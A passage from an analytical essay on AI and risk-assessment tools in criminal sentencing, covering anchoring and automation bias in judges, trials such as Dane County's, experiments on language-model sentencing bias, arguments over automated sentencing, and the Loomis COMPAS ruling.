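The cases in these studies were hypothetical. For real sentences, Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. They found that recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake affected the sentences judges passed. Their study is the closest parallel to a faulty sentencing program, but it doesn't separate the two mechanisms, since some judges may have trusted the arithmetic and others may have doubted it but still started from the number.

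Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from outside courts. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable. It also describes RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia uses to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend.

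The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 18% applies only to prisoners in the high-risk group. If most prisoners are in lower-risk groups and do not reoffend, officials could agree with the tool almost every time and usually be right. A better test would be how often officials accept a high-risk classification when other evidence in the file contradicts it.

### Why a departure rate cannot show influence

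Anchoring is hard to see in court records because an anchored judge still departs from the recommendation. If a judge would give *o* months on his own, the program recommends *r*, and the judge gives the recommendation a weight of *w*, the sentence is:

(1 − *w*) × *o* + *w* × *r*

For the magistrate described earlier, who would have given 6 months, saw a recommendation of 10 and settled on 8, *w* is ½. The court records a departure, just as it would if the magistrate had ignored the recommendation and given 6. Whenever *o* and *r* differ, every value of *w* below 1 produces a departure, so the low share of recommendations that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed does not measure how far the recommendations moved the sentences that departed from them.

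A high rate of agreement is no better as a measure, as the UK pre-sentence reports showed. In the mathematical model in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), judges agree with an algorithm at least as often as they respond to it, and may agree more often.

A court could measure the program's influence by asking judges to record a provisional sentence before they see its recommendation. If a judge writes down 6 months, sees a recommendation of 10 and imposes 8, he has moved two months of a possible four, so *w* is one half. Alternatively, the court could choose at random which cases get a recommendation and compare the sentences in those cases with the rest.

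In a randomised comparison, the average sentence may not reveal the system's effect, because a recommendation close to the average raises some sentences and lowers others. Researchers would also have to compare how much sentences vary.

Something similar happened in a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a widely used American tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested before trial. A single judge made the bail decisions, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The researchers had the tool's recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only about half. The table shows how often the judge imposed cash bail, based on the trial's counts.

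| Tool's recommendation | Judge had not seen it | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release without cash bail | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The rows above the bottom one show that the judge moved towards the tool's recommendation both when it was for cash bail and when it was not, although the bottom row on its own suggests that the recommendations had no effect. Defendants for whom the tool recommended cash bail were more likely to get it if the judge had seen the recommendation, even though the judge was free to overrule it every time.

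The judge's decision agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about six percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it. In the half of the trial where the judge never saw the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30% of cases, which matches the rate at which the Harvard Gazette reported that the judge rejected it.

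One judge's behaviour is limited evidence of what others will do. The trial design may also have reduced the effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* includes a model in which judges become more responsive to recommendations as they see them in a larger share of their cases. Under that model, a trial that withheld half the recommendations would understate the influence of a tool that courts used every time. However, judges in Virginia used the scores less as the years passed, which suggests the reverse.

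### What happens in real courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research on risk assessment tools into three questions. The first is predictive validity, or how well a tool predicts what it is meant to predict. The second, which they call "AI-versus-Human", is whether it predicts better than a judge. The third, "AI-plus-Human", is how its advice affects judges' decisions. They compare the sequence to drug trials, which first test basic safety, then compare the drug with a placebo or existing treatment, and finally measure its effect on patients. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A tool can predict well but no better than judges do, or predict better than judges but have no effect on their decisions because they ignore it.

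It is hard to test whether a program recommends more accurate sentences than judges do, because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to the language models GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, which is good evidence that the models were consistent. All the models were also closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves were, and the study took this as a sign that well-prompted models can be more accurate. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because using the average as a benchmark rewards low variation. A program that always returned the judges' average would get a perfect score, even if the judges as a group were far too lenient towards rape.

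Studies of judges who receive advice have produced mixed results, and *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reviews many of them. One analysis combined 22 studies covering more than 1.4 million people and found that risk assessment tools slightly reduced the use of custody. Half of the studies had a risk of bias, and when the researchers removed those, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

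Results differ from place to place. In Travis County, Texas, judges detained fewer people before trial after the county introduced a tool. In a randomised trial in Polk County, Iowa, the Public Safety Assessment led to more releases without money bail and more high bonds, with no matching change in reoffending. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a larger effect, based on over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia, and signs of discrimination against Black offenders.

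Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence so far that judges rely too much on the tools. They point to frequent overrides and to the Dane County trial, where the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rates. This is reasonable evidence against widespread automation bias, since judges who accepted every recommendation would not override so often. It is much weaker evidence against anchoring, because a judge can override a recommendation and still be anchored by it.

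That conclusion also rests mainly on risk scores. A score of 34 points does not translate directly into a number of months. Malaysia's program recommends a sentence in months, so it could anchor the judge's decision much more directly. Evidence from Kentucky partly supports this worry, because a recommendation changed judges' decisions there even when they already had the score. The best guess is that sentence recommendations influence judges more than risk scores do, but nobody has yet measured this in Malaysia.

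### Deferring to bad advice and ignoring good advice

Judges who overrule a program can also harm defendants. Suppose a program gives poor recommendations in 20 of every 100 cases. A judge overrules it 30 times, correcting 15 poor recommendations but replacing 15 good ones with something worse. There are still 20 poor outcomes, 15 of them for different defendants. Overruling reduces the number of errors only if the judge is right more than half the time when overruling.

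Many bail judges seem to fall short of this standard. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of one US city between 2016 and 2020. Of the judges who could overrule the algorithm's recommendation on release, 90% did worse than the algorithm would have done.

The judges who did better may have used information that the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. The study covered only 62 judges, so the tenth who did better would be about six people.

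Another study they describe, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In a simulation, following the researchers' algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. In Dane County, by contrast, deferring to the tool would have led to more errors than the judge made, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

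Whether a judge's discretion benefits defendants depends on both the tool and the judge. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, more experienced professionals relied less on the AI, which protected them against its errors but could also lead them to disregard good advice.

Good advice is even harder to identify in sentencing than in bail decisions. Bail judges in Kleinberg's data could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so researchers could check their decisions against what happened later. A sentencing judge may depart from the system's advice for reasons other than risk, as Virginia's judges did with young defendants.

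Some departures from the tool's advice are hard to defend on any view of punishment. Nielsen and colleagues report that Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges who departed from the advice tended to be harsher towards Black people. A Black defendant with a low risk score might have been better off if the judge had been less free to ignore the score.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

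The simplest remedy for anchoring is to make the judge choose a sentence before seeing the system's recommendation. Agudo and colleagues tested this order with 150 people from Spain, who judged defendants accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. In each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed to the same verdict. The researchers also showed them a deliberately wrong assessment from an AI system, some before they made their own judgement and others afterwards. The wrong assessment made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

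They also describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, by Green and Chen, participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the algorithm's first and those who never saw it. In the other, people choosing healthier meals resisted wrong AI advice better if they had already made a choice, though not completely.

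Deciding first may also lead people to stick to a wrong answer when the program is right. In another experiment, participants who predicted reoffending and then saw a program's prediction changed their answer in only 7% of cases. Green and Chen's results suggest that the benefit of deciding first outweighs this drawback, but most of these participants were members of the public working online, and none of them had to sentence a real person.

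The provisional sentence could itself become an anchor. In research on whether language models have the same weakness, Wills notes that judges and other legal professionals are influenced by the order of the evidence and by having to give a judgement partway through a case. A judge who wrote down a 12-month sentence before hearing about the defendant's addiction might find it hard to reduce it to 6 months. He should therefore record the figure after both sides have finished, when he would otherwise be ready to pass sentence.

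This would be easy to build into Malaysia's program, which could withhold its recommendation until the magistrate had entered a provisional sentence. At the first hearing in Kota Kinabalu, the magistrate heard both sides before opening the program, but the press account does not mention her recording a provisional sentence. The change would not save time, and a judge in a hurry could type in a number without thinking.

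Having judges form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation would also fail if the recommendation reached them through somebody else. The University of Cologne's *When algorithms meet justice* (2026) draws on fieldwork with Chinese prosecutors, who found it very difficult to depart from an AI's figure once they had seen it. If a prosecutor then asks the court for that sentence, the judge hears the figure without opening the program. Prosecutors' requests can carry great weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail judges who claimed to consider many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Prosecutors and probation officers would therefore also have to form their own views before seeing the AI's figure.

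### Written reasons and training

Courts often require reasons only when a judge departs from a recommendation. Following it is therefore easier, and it also gives the judge the protection from blame that Albright describes. Requiring reasons in both cases would make the effort more equal. A judge who followed a recommendation of ten months could be required to state which facts made the case typical and confirm that the information on the form was correct. In the earlier example, he would then have a good chance of noticing that the previous conviction was a mistake.

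Giving reasons is a better remedy for automation bias than for anchoring, because judges do not always report what influenced them. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) studied judges in China, who are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for their judgments. In surveys, most had said that precedent mattered little to them. In the experiment, they usually read earlier cases before the statutes and spent more time on the cases, which appeared to influence them significantly, but they rarely mentioned the cases in their reasons. The ban on citing precedent probably explains part of this omission, but people may also fail to notice an influence. According to Government Technology, participants in research by Green and Chen gave more weight to risk after seeing an algorithm's assessment and did not seem to realise that their priorities had changed.

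A duty to give reasons can also become a formality. Nielsen and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the practitioners who had to use risk assessment tools complied only formally, often making decisions inconsistent with the results. Judges could similarly paste the same explanation into every judgment. Some might avoid having to explain a departure by changing what they enter into the system. A judge who wanted a shorter sentence in a rape case could answer "no" to the question about the victim's distress, get a lower recommendation and follow it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithms tended to move discretion into less visible parts of the work.

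Training can change how judges use AI, but it is less clear whether it helps them catch errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One received JudgeGPT, a language model assistant for Pakistani law, with training on how to use it. Another received the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course. The training also steered them towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to spot.

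Districts with a median share of these trained judges resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. Mehmood and colleagues take the drop in appeals as a sign that quality did not suffer. But a defendant is unlikely to appeal against an influence he does not know about, so the appeal rate is a poor measure of whether judges relied too much on the assistant. A court could test this more directly by including deliberately wrong recommendations in training exercises and counting how many the judges corrected.

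## Should a machine ever pass sentence without a human?

Automated sentencing would remove the judge, so the problem of judges deferring to a recommendation would no longer arise. No court appears to sentence people this way in criminal cases, but some philosophers and legal scholars take the idea seriously because judges sentence inconsistently and are sometimes biased.

### The robot judges of Estonia and China

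In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the Wired article misleading and denied that Estonia's public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition".

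The ministry did plan to automate a simple procedure for payment orders. One department of one courthouse handles these cases, which make up about half of all civil cases. The ministry's two machine learning projects at the time transcribed hearings and anonymised court decisions. *Robot judge*, by the law firm Ellex, also found no AI judges in use in Estonia. The original story was about small civil disputes, so it was never evidence that software was sentencing criminals.

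Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a declaration by China's cabinet, the State Council, that it intends to introduce "intelligent courts" that use AI in judicial decisions, including sentencing. But the case-search and warning systems that researchers and journalists have described in China put pressure on judges without replacing them, since a warning about an unusual sentence is useful only if a judge is responsible for the sentence.

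Sabra's survey of courts in Asia, Africa and Latin America found no system that issued final decisions on its own. The survey did not cover every country, but neither of these well-known stories contradicts its finding. Loose wording may explain some of the confusion. For example, Ryberg writes that systems that "determine sentences" for rape and drug possession are already in use and cites Malaysia, although magistrates pass the sentences there.

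### The case for replacing judges

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, Vincent Chiao argues that people should compare sentencing software with what courts did before it, not with an ideal that no court has reached. By this test, a program with known faults, such as penalizing defendants for being unemployed, could still be an improvement.

Reducing inconsistency between judges is the most promising way for a machine to improve sentencing. Ryberg's *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* examines the argument that machine learning could do this. A recommendation makes two judges' sentences more alike only to the extent that they follow it. A conventional program that passed sentence itself would remove the disparity, because the same entries would always produce the same sentence.

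Such a program could do better than judges even if it was always wrong. Let *t* be the correct sentence, *m* the average sentence that judges give on the same facts, and *σ* the standard deviation, which measures how widely their sentences spread. The judges' average squared error is:

(*m* − *t*)² + *σ*²

If the correct sentence is 8 months and judges give 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, their mean squared error is 4 + 16 = 20. A program that always gave 10 months would be as harsh as the judges on average, but its error would be 4. It would still have a lower error than the judges if it always gave 12 months (16), but not if it always gave 13 (25). These results depend on the choice to square the errors, which makes one error of four months as bad as sixteen errors of one month and treats a month too many as no worse than a month too few.

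The philosopher Frej Thomsen goes further than Chiao. According to Ryberg, Thomsen sees strong reasons for fully automated sentencing but wants people to write the rules, because a program trained on past cases would repeat any excessive harshness in those cases.

*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* agrees with Chiao that a small improvement on current practice is worth having, but argues that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what ideal it is meant to approach. The formula has the same weakness, since nobody can calculate an error without a value for *t*.

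### Which sentence is correct?

Ryberg asks how a court should choose between two sentencing programs, α and β, if their developers had already solved the problems of bias, secrecy and cost. He considers three ways of deciding which program is better at sentencing.

A court choosing between two programs could prefer the one whose sentences are closer to those judges would have given. Ryberg calls this the indistinguishability criterion, and both Mohd Nizam's definition of accuracy and the study of retired judges relied on a similar test. Ryberg rejects it because judges can be wrong. Hospitals that use software to read scans hope it will find what radiologists miss, but a program that copied radiologists perfectly would miss the same things.

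A court could instead prefer the program whose sentences fit the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this is right in principle but of little use in practice. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and none of the main theories produces exact sentences. Anyone who judges punishment by its consequences would have to know whether seven months in prison does more good than six, and the evidence is rarely that precise. Anyone who judges it by what offenders deserve can rank crimes by seriousness, but a ranking does not fix the length of any sentence. Terms of one, two and three years fit the same ranking as terms of five, ten and fifteen.

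The third possibility is to prefer the more lenient program, because many theorists, whether they care about consequences or desert, think courts punish too severely. Andreas von Hirsch has argued that even the most serious crimes should seldom bring more than five years in prison. Five of the six starting points in the English rape guideline exceed this. The test works if one program is more lenient in every case, but Ryberg gives an example in which neither is.

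| Offender | α | β | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 4 months | α |
| B | 6 months | 3 months | β |
| C | 8 months | 9 months | α |
| Total | 17 months | 16 months | β |

If all six sentences are too harsh, β imposes one month less of undeserved prison time in total, while α gives two of the three offenders shorter sentences. Ryberg knows of no desert theorist who has explained how to compare the two. Douglas, a critic, proposed a test based on sentences across a range of cases. In a later reply, Ryberg agreed that this would avoid the problem of mixed results, but he thought that gaps in the theory of punishment would often prevent anyone from applying it.

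Ryberg's argument weakens any claim that a program sentences better than judges, but it doesn't show that judges should keep sentencing, because nobody can prove their sentences correct either. It also strengthens the case for the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's rule against using a program that people cannot understand when an understandable one performs equally well. A court has no reason to accept a program it cannot understand if developers cannot show that it sentences better than an understandable one.

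Some faults can also be detected without knowing the correct sentence. A program is defective under almost any theory of sentencing if it gives different sentences for the same facts, changes the sentence because of a legally irrelevant fact, or punishes a minor offence more severely than a serious one of the same kind. Researchers have begun testing language models for the first two faults.

### What happens when language models sentence

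Language models have done fairly well in experiments that compared them with retired judges and with real court records. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that the models' sentences varied less than the retired judges'. It tested prompts with no examples, with a few examples, and with instructions to reason step by step. A pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), compared models' sentences with those that courts had passed. The two correlated strongly and were about equally severe. The models' answers were also consistent across runs and across models.

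A much larger Chinese experiment had far worse results. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, started with 1,100 criminal judgments and altered one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the trial was broadcast online. They varied 65 characteristics and left out crimes for which the law might treat a characteristic as relevant, as with a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts.

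Changing a detail that should not matter changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average, even at the setting that makes a model's answers least random. Some of these changes could be noise, since models can answer the same question differently even at that setting, so the researchers checked whether sentences moved in a consistent direction. They tested 96 altered details for each model, so at the 10% significance level about ten would look significant by chance. Of the 15 models tested at the least random setting, 14 had more significant results than chance could explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models. When the defendant's sex mattered, the models were generally more lenient towards women, and studies have found the same of human judges.

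The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so an average this high means that many of the models' sentences were several times as long as the real ones. The models that came closest to the real sentences tended to be more biased, as one would expect if the courts' own sentences contain bias.

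The Chinese results are much worse than those of the pilot study, and it is hard to say why. Differences in country, offence and prompt may all have contributed. Hu and colleagues mostly used small or medium-sized models that do not reason before answering, though the one reasoning model they tried, from DeepSeek, was not clearly fairer. They found no sign that newer models were fairer than older ones, but they tested no models from after 2025. Their findings are a good reason to test any model before a court uses it, but we can't infer much from them about how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

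Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, used even older models, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, both from 2023. They wrote indictments for theft under Polish law, which allows three months to five years in prison, and varied the thief's sex, the number of children and the value of the stolen goods. The models' sentences varied with these details, especially for women with children. The researchers treated the value of the goods as legally irrelevant, which is doubtful because many people would think a larger theft more serious, but this does not affect their results on sex and children. In the part of the experiment on sex, LLaMA gave no usable answer to 35 of 600 prompts and Mixtral gave none to 40, so an automated court would need a judge for at least those cases.

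GPT-4o, a 2024 model, seemed almost too resistant to irrelevant facts in a different kind of case. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used the model to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a fictional war crimes appeal. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy swayed the human judges somewhat, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, while the model ignored sympathy and followed precedent.

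The difference may arise because the appeal depended on a legal rule, and precedent pointed to an answer, while a sentencing judge has to choose a number within a wide range. No rule makes 14 months right and 16 wrong, so there is more room for a defendant's sex or wealth to influence the sentence. If this explanation is right, a model that passes a test of legal reasoning could still sentence badly.

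NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which three 2024 models, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acted as jurors deciding guilt in sexual assault cases. They were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. No published experiment appears to test language models specifically on sentencing for drug possession.

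### Individual cases, mercy and changing standards

A common objection to automated sentencing is that punishment must fit the individual, while software treats each defendant as a member of a group. Judges generalise too, for example when they assume that someone with ten convictions will probably reoffend. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) discusses the objection as it applies to risk assessment tools, and argues that Peter Singer's principle that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them, can justify using such tools. But a defendant can explain to a judge why he is an exception, even if nobody foresaw his situation. A program with a fixed form cannot take in that explanation, but a language model can because it reads ordinary text, so the objection is weaker against language models than against a program like Malaysia's. However, the Chinese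 experiment suggests that a model able to respond to anything it reads about a defendant may also respond to his wealth.

Mercy raises a similar difficulty. In a passage quoted by Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, Posner and Saran consider it a strength that human judges "are able to depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes". GPT-4o decided cases much as law students did in the same experiment, which Posner and Saran take as a sign that it was a worse judge than the professionals. This assumes that the professionals were right to let sympathy affect them, and a defendant who got less sympathy for the same conduct could reasonably disagree.

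Sentencing rules already include much of what people call mercy. Remorse, youth and addiction can count as mitigating factors, and a program could apply them to everyone who qualifies. Judges would still be better at showing mercy for reasons that nobody had thought to write down.

Charles Hector Fernandez points out that sentences change with the times. Developers can update a program to keep up, and could change every future sentence in a day, while judges change their habits slowly and unevenly. But developers would need to know the new standard, and judges' own decisions are one of the places where it appears. If magistrates start to prefer treatment to short prison terms, a program trained on their sentences will eventually reflect the change. Once the program passes every sentence and trains on its own output, however, an average sentence of ten months will stay at ten months until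 someone outside the courts decides to change it.

### Being heard and being blamed

A defendant can also claim a right to be heard by someone who can answer for the decision. Language models can produce reasons for a sentence, but Eric Posner said that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", according to the University of Chicago Law School.

Judges' stated reasons also differ from their motives to some extent, as the experiment by Liu and colleagues in China suggested. Posner himself thinks courts justify decisions differently from how they make them. So this mismatch is not enough to disqualify software. A better argument against letting software pass sentence is that a judge has to face the defendant, put his name to the sentence and live with having passed it. A government could make an official answer for the program's sentences, but that official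 would not have heard the defendant.

Consent might answer part of this objection. Sinha (2026) reports in *UK judge says AI will decide cases* that Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, thinks AI will inevitably decide some cases, but warns against autonomous decisions unless the parties give fully informed consent. Two companies in a contract dispute could agree to this on fairly equal terms. A man in custody who is told that a program can sentence him today, or a judge can in six weeks, is under much more pressure to agree.

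Punishment takes away money or liberty, but it also condemns what the offender did, and denunciation is one of the purposes of sentencing in Victoria. The objection about blame is that only a moral agent, someone who can understand right and wrong and be responsible for acting on them, can condemn anyone. According to The Star's *CJ* (2026), Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid, took a similar position when he told a conference that AI has no place on the bench because it cannot replicate conscience, compassion and moral judgement.

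The length of a prison sentence is one of the main ways a court shows how wrong it thinks a crime was, so software that chooses between five years and ten is doing part of the condemning. The best reply is that the community condemns the offender through its laws and the guilty verdict, and the program only works out the amount, as a speed camera does when it issues an automatic fine. People accept those fines, but a speeding fine carries little blame. Someone who thinks prison is only for deterrence or public protection has no reason to object to the software on this ground.

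Better software would not answer the objections about being heard and being blamed. In *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, Neilson (2026) reports that Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, has said he lies awake fearing that AI could one day produce outcomes as learned as those of human judges, but fairer and more predictable. If it did, the worry that software sentences individuals badly would mostly disappear, but a defendant could still object that no person had judged him.

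### How close may AI come to judgement?

In a speech to Australian judges in Brisbane on 9 October 2026, Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, argued that courts should be more restrained in using AI the closer it comes to exercising judgement. PR Newswire's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) summarises the speech.

Menon thinks the case for using AI in a judge's work is strongest for gathering information, weaker for analysing the material or proposing an outcome, and weakest for writing the judge's reasons. He bases this ranking on three requirements for sound decisions: judicial integrity, fair procedure and effective institutions. AI mainly helps with effectiveness, because it is fast, cheap to use on a large scale and generally reliable, but he does not think effectiveness can justify every use.

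On this scale, a database of past sentences is the easiest tool to accept, and Malaysia's program belongs in the middle because it proposes an outcome. Menon is stricter about software that writes reasons than about software that proposes sentences, though a defendant may think the sentence matters more. Being stricter about reasons makes more sense if writing them is how a judge finds out whether a sentence can be justified. A judge who cannot write a convincing explanation for a recommended ten months may change the sentence, but loses that check if software also writes the explanation.

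Automated sentencing lies beyond the end of this scale, since Menon said that AI cannot bear judicial responsibility or reproduce the human encounter in a fair hearing. He also warned of three risks when judges work with software: relying on it too much, losing skills, and what he called hidden institutional delegation. Such delegation could lead to automated sentencing without anyone deciding to allow it. If magistrates approved every recommendation after a few seconds, they would still be passing sentence in law, but the program's output would determine the punishment.

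### Minor drug possession and rape

The objections to sentencing by machine are much stronger for rape than for minor drug possession. Sentencing for rape depends far more on a judge's assessment of people and relationships, and the sentences are long and carry heavy blame. The victim also has an interest in who passes sentence, since she may want a person with authority to acknowledge what the offender did to her. The defendant, who may spend ten years in prison, has at least as strong a claim to be heard by a person.

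When someone is caught with a small amount of a drug for personal use, the main facts are simple and the blame is slight. Some people think possession should not be a crime at all, in which case any sentence is wrong, whether a judge or a program chooses it. If the only possible punishment were a small fine, and the defendant could ask a judge to decide the case afresh, automated sentencing would be hard to condemn in principle.

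Possessing even a small amount of a drug can bring a serious punishment. In Malaysia, defendants with less than a fifth of a gramme of methamphetamine have received sentences of nine months or more. A person facing nine months in prison has a strong claim to a hearing whatever the offence, so the severity of the punishment is a better basis than the type of offence for deciding when a case needs a human judge. Even a fine can be the wrong response to addiction, and a person with an addiction may be the least likely to use a right to see a judge.

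Courts would not need AI for the cases easiest to automate. If the law fixed a fine by the type and weight of the drug, a published table would give the same answer every time, and the defendant could check it. A program that learns from past sentences is useful mainly when many facts affect the result in ways nobody has written down, which is also when a defendant most needs a judge to listen.

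## Who answers for an AI-assisted sentence, and how can it be challenged?

A program recommends ten months for a man convicted of drug possession, the magistrate imposes ten months, and the man thinks the recommendation was wrong. Perhaps someone entered another person's conviction on the form, or the program added time because he has no job. To challenge the sentence, he needs to know that the court used a program, what the court entered, and how those entries produced ten months. He also needs a court that will hear his challenge and someone with the power to correct the fault.

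### The case of Eric Loomis

The best-known ruling on such a challenge is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the dropped charges.

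The pre-sentence report contained COMPAS scores, which put Loomis at high risk of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

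Loomis argued that this use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, in three ways.

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret | He could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, and argue that the scores were wrong |
| COMPAS predicts how groups behave, so he did not get an individual sentence | A score may be one factor among several, but not the deciding one |
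| COMPAS takes sex into account | This makes its predictions more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex |

No justice dissented, but the court limited what judges may do with the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

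- Northpointe has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, nobody has completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
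- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted these warnings updated as new research appeared.

The court's limits are hard to reconcile with the uses it allowed. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone, but may use it to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. For a borderline offender, these are the same decision. Loomis's judge had named the scores as a reason for ruling out probation, yet the court found that they had not determined the outcome. It accepted the judge's later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without them. He may well have believed this, but research on anchoring suggests that people are often unaware of what influenced them. The court had firmer ground in a concession by Loomis's lawyer, who said he would not have challenged the same sentence if the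 judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

The warnings may not help much either. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders' risk does not learn by how much, and so cannot correct the score. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction that is clear in principle but hard to check from a judge's remarks. Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they used it. She also objected that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe. Lawyers at the hearing could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked, and she wrote that "the court needed all the help it could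 get."

### What later decisions did

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review the ruling. The State of Wisconsin (2017) argued in response that the issue was new and that other courts needed time to work on it first. As far as the state knew, the only other court to have analysed it in detail was Indiana's highest court, which had reached the same conclusion. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, so the ruling binds courts only in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals applied it in *State v. Brandon A. Jones*, where another judge had referred to COMPAS. The defendant's own lawyer had reported that the appeal had no merit.

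An Iowa trial judge relied partly on STATIC-99R and SOTIPS, two tools made for sexual offenders, in sentencing Sean Gordon to up to ten years in prison, according to Midpage, a legal research site. The state's court of appeals reversed the sentence because no statute or administrative rule specifically authorised judges to use the tools, as Iowa Courts' *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018) records. The Iowa Supreme Court then threw out that decision and restored the sentence because Gordon had not raised his due process argument at the sentencing hearing, according to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Decisions 2018* (2018).

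The court rejected similar arguments in two other cases on the same day. Justia's *State v. Guise* overstates one of these rulings by summarising it as a finding that using a risk tool did not violate due process. The Iowa Supreme Court (2018) relied on its holding in Gordon's case that a defendant cannot raise the argument for the first time on appeal, so it did not decide whether the argument would succeed if a lawyer raised it in time.

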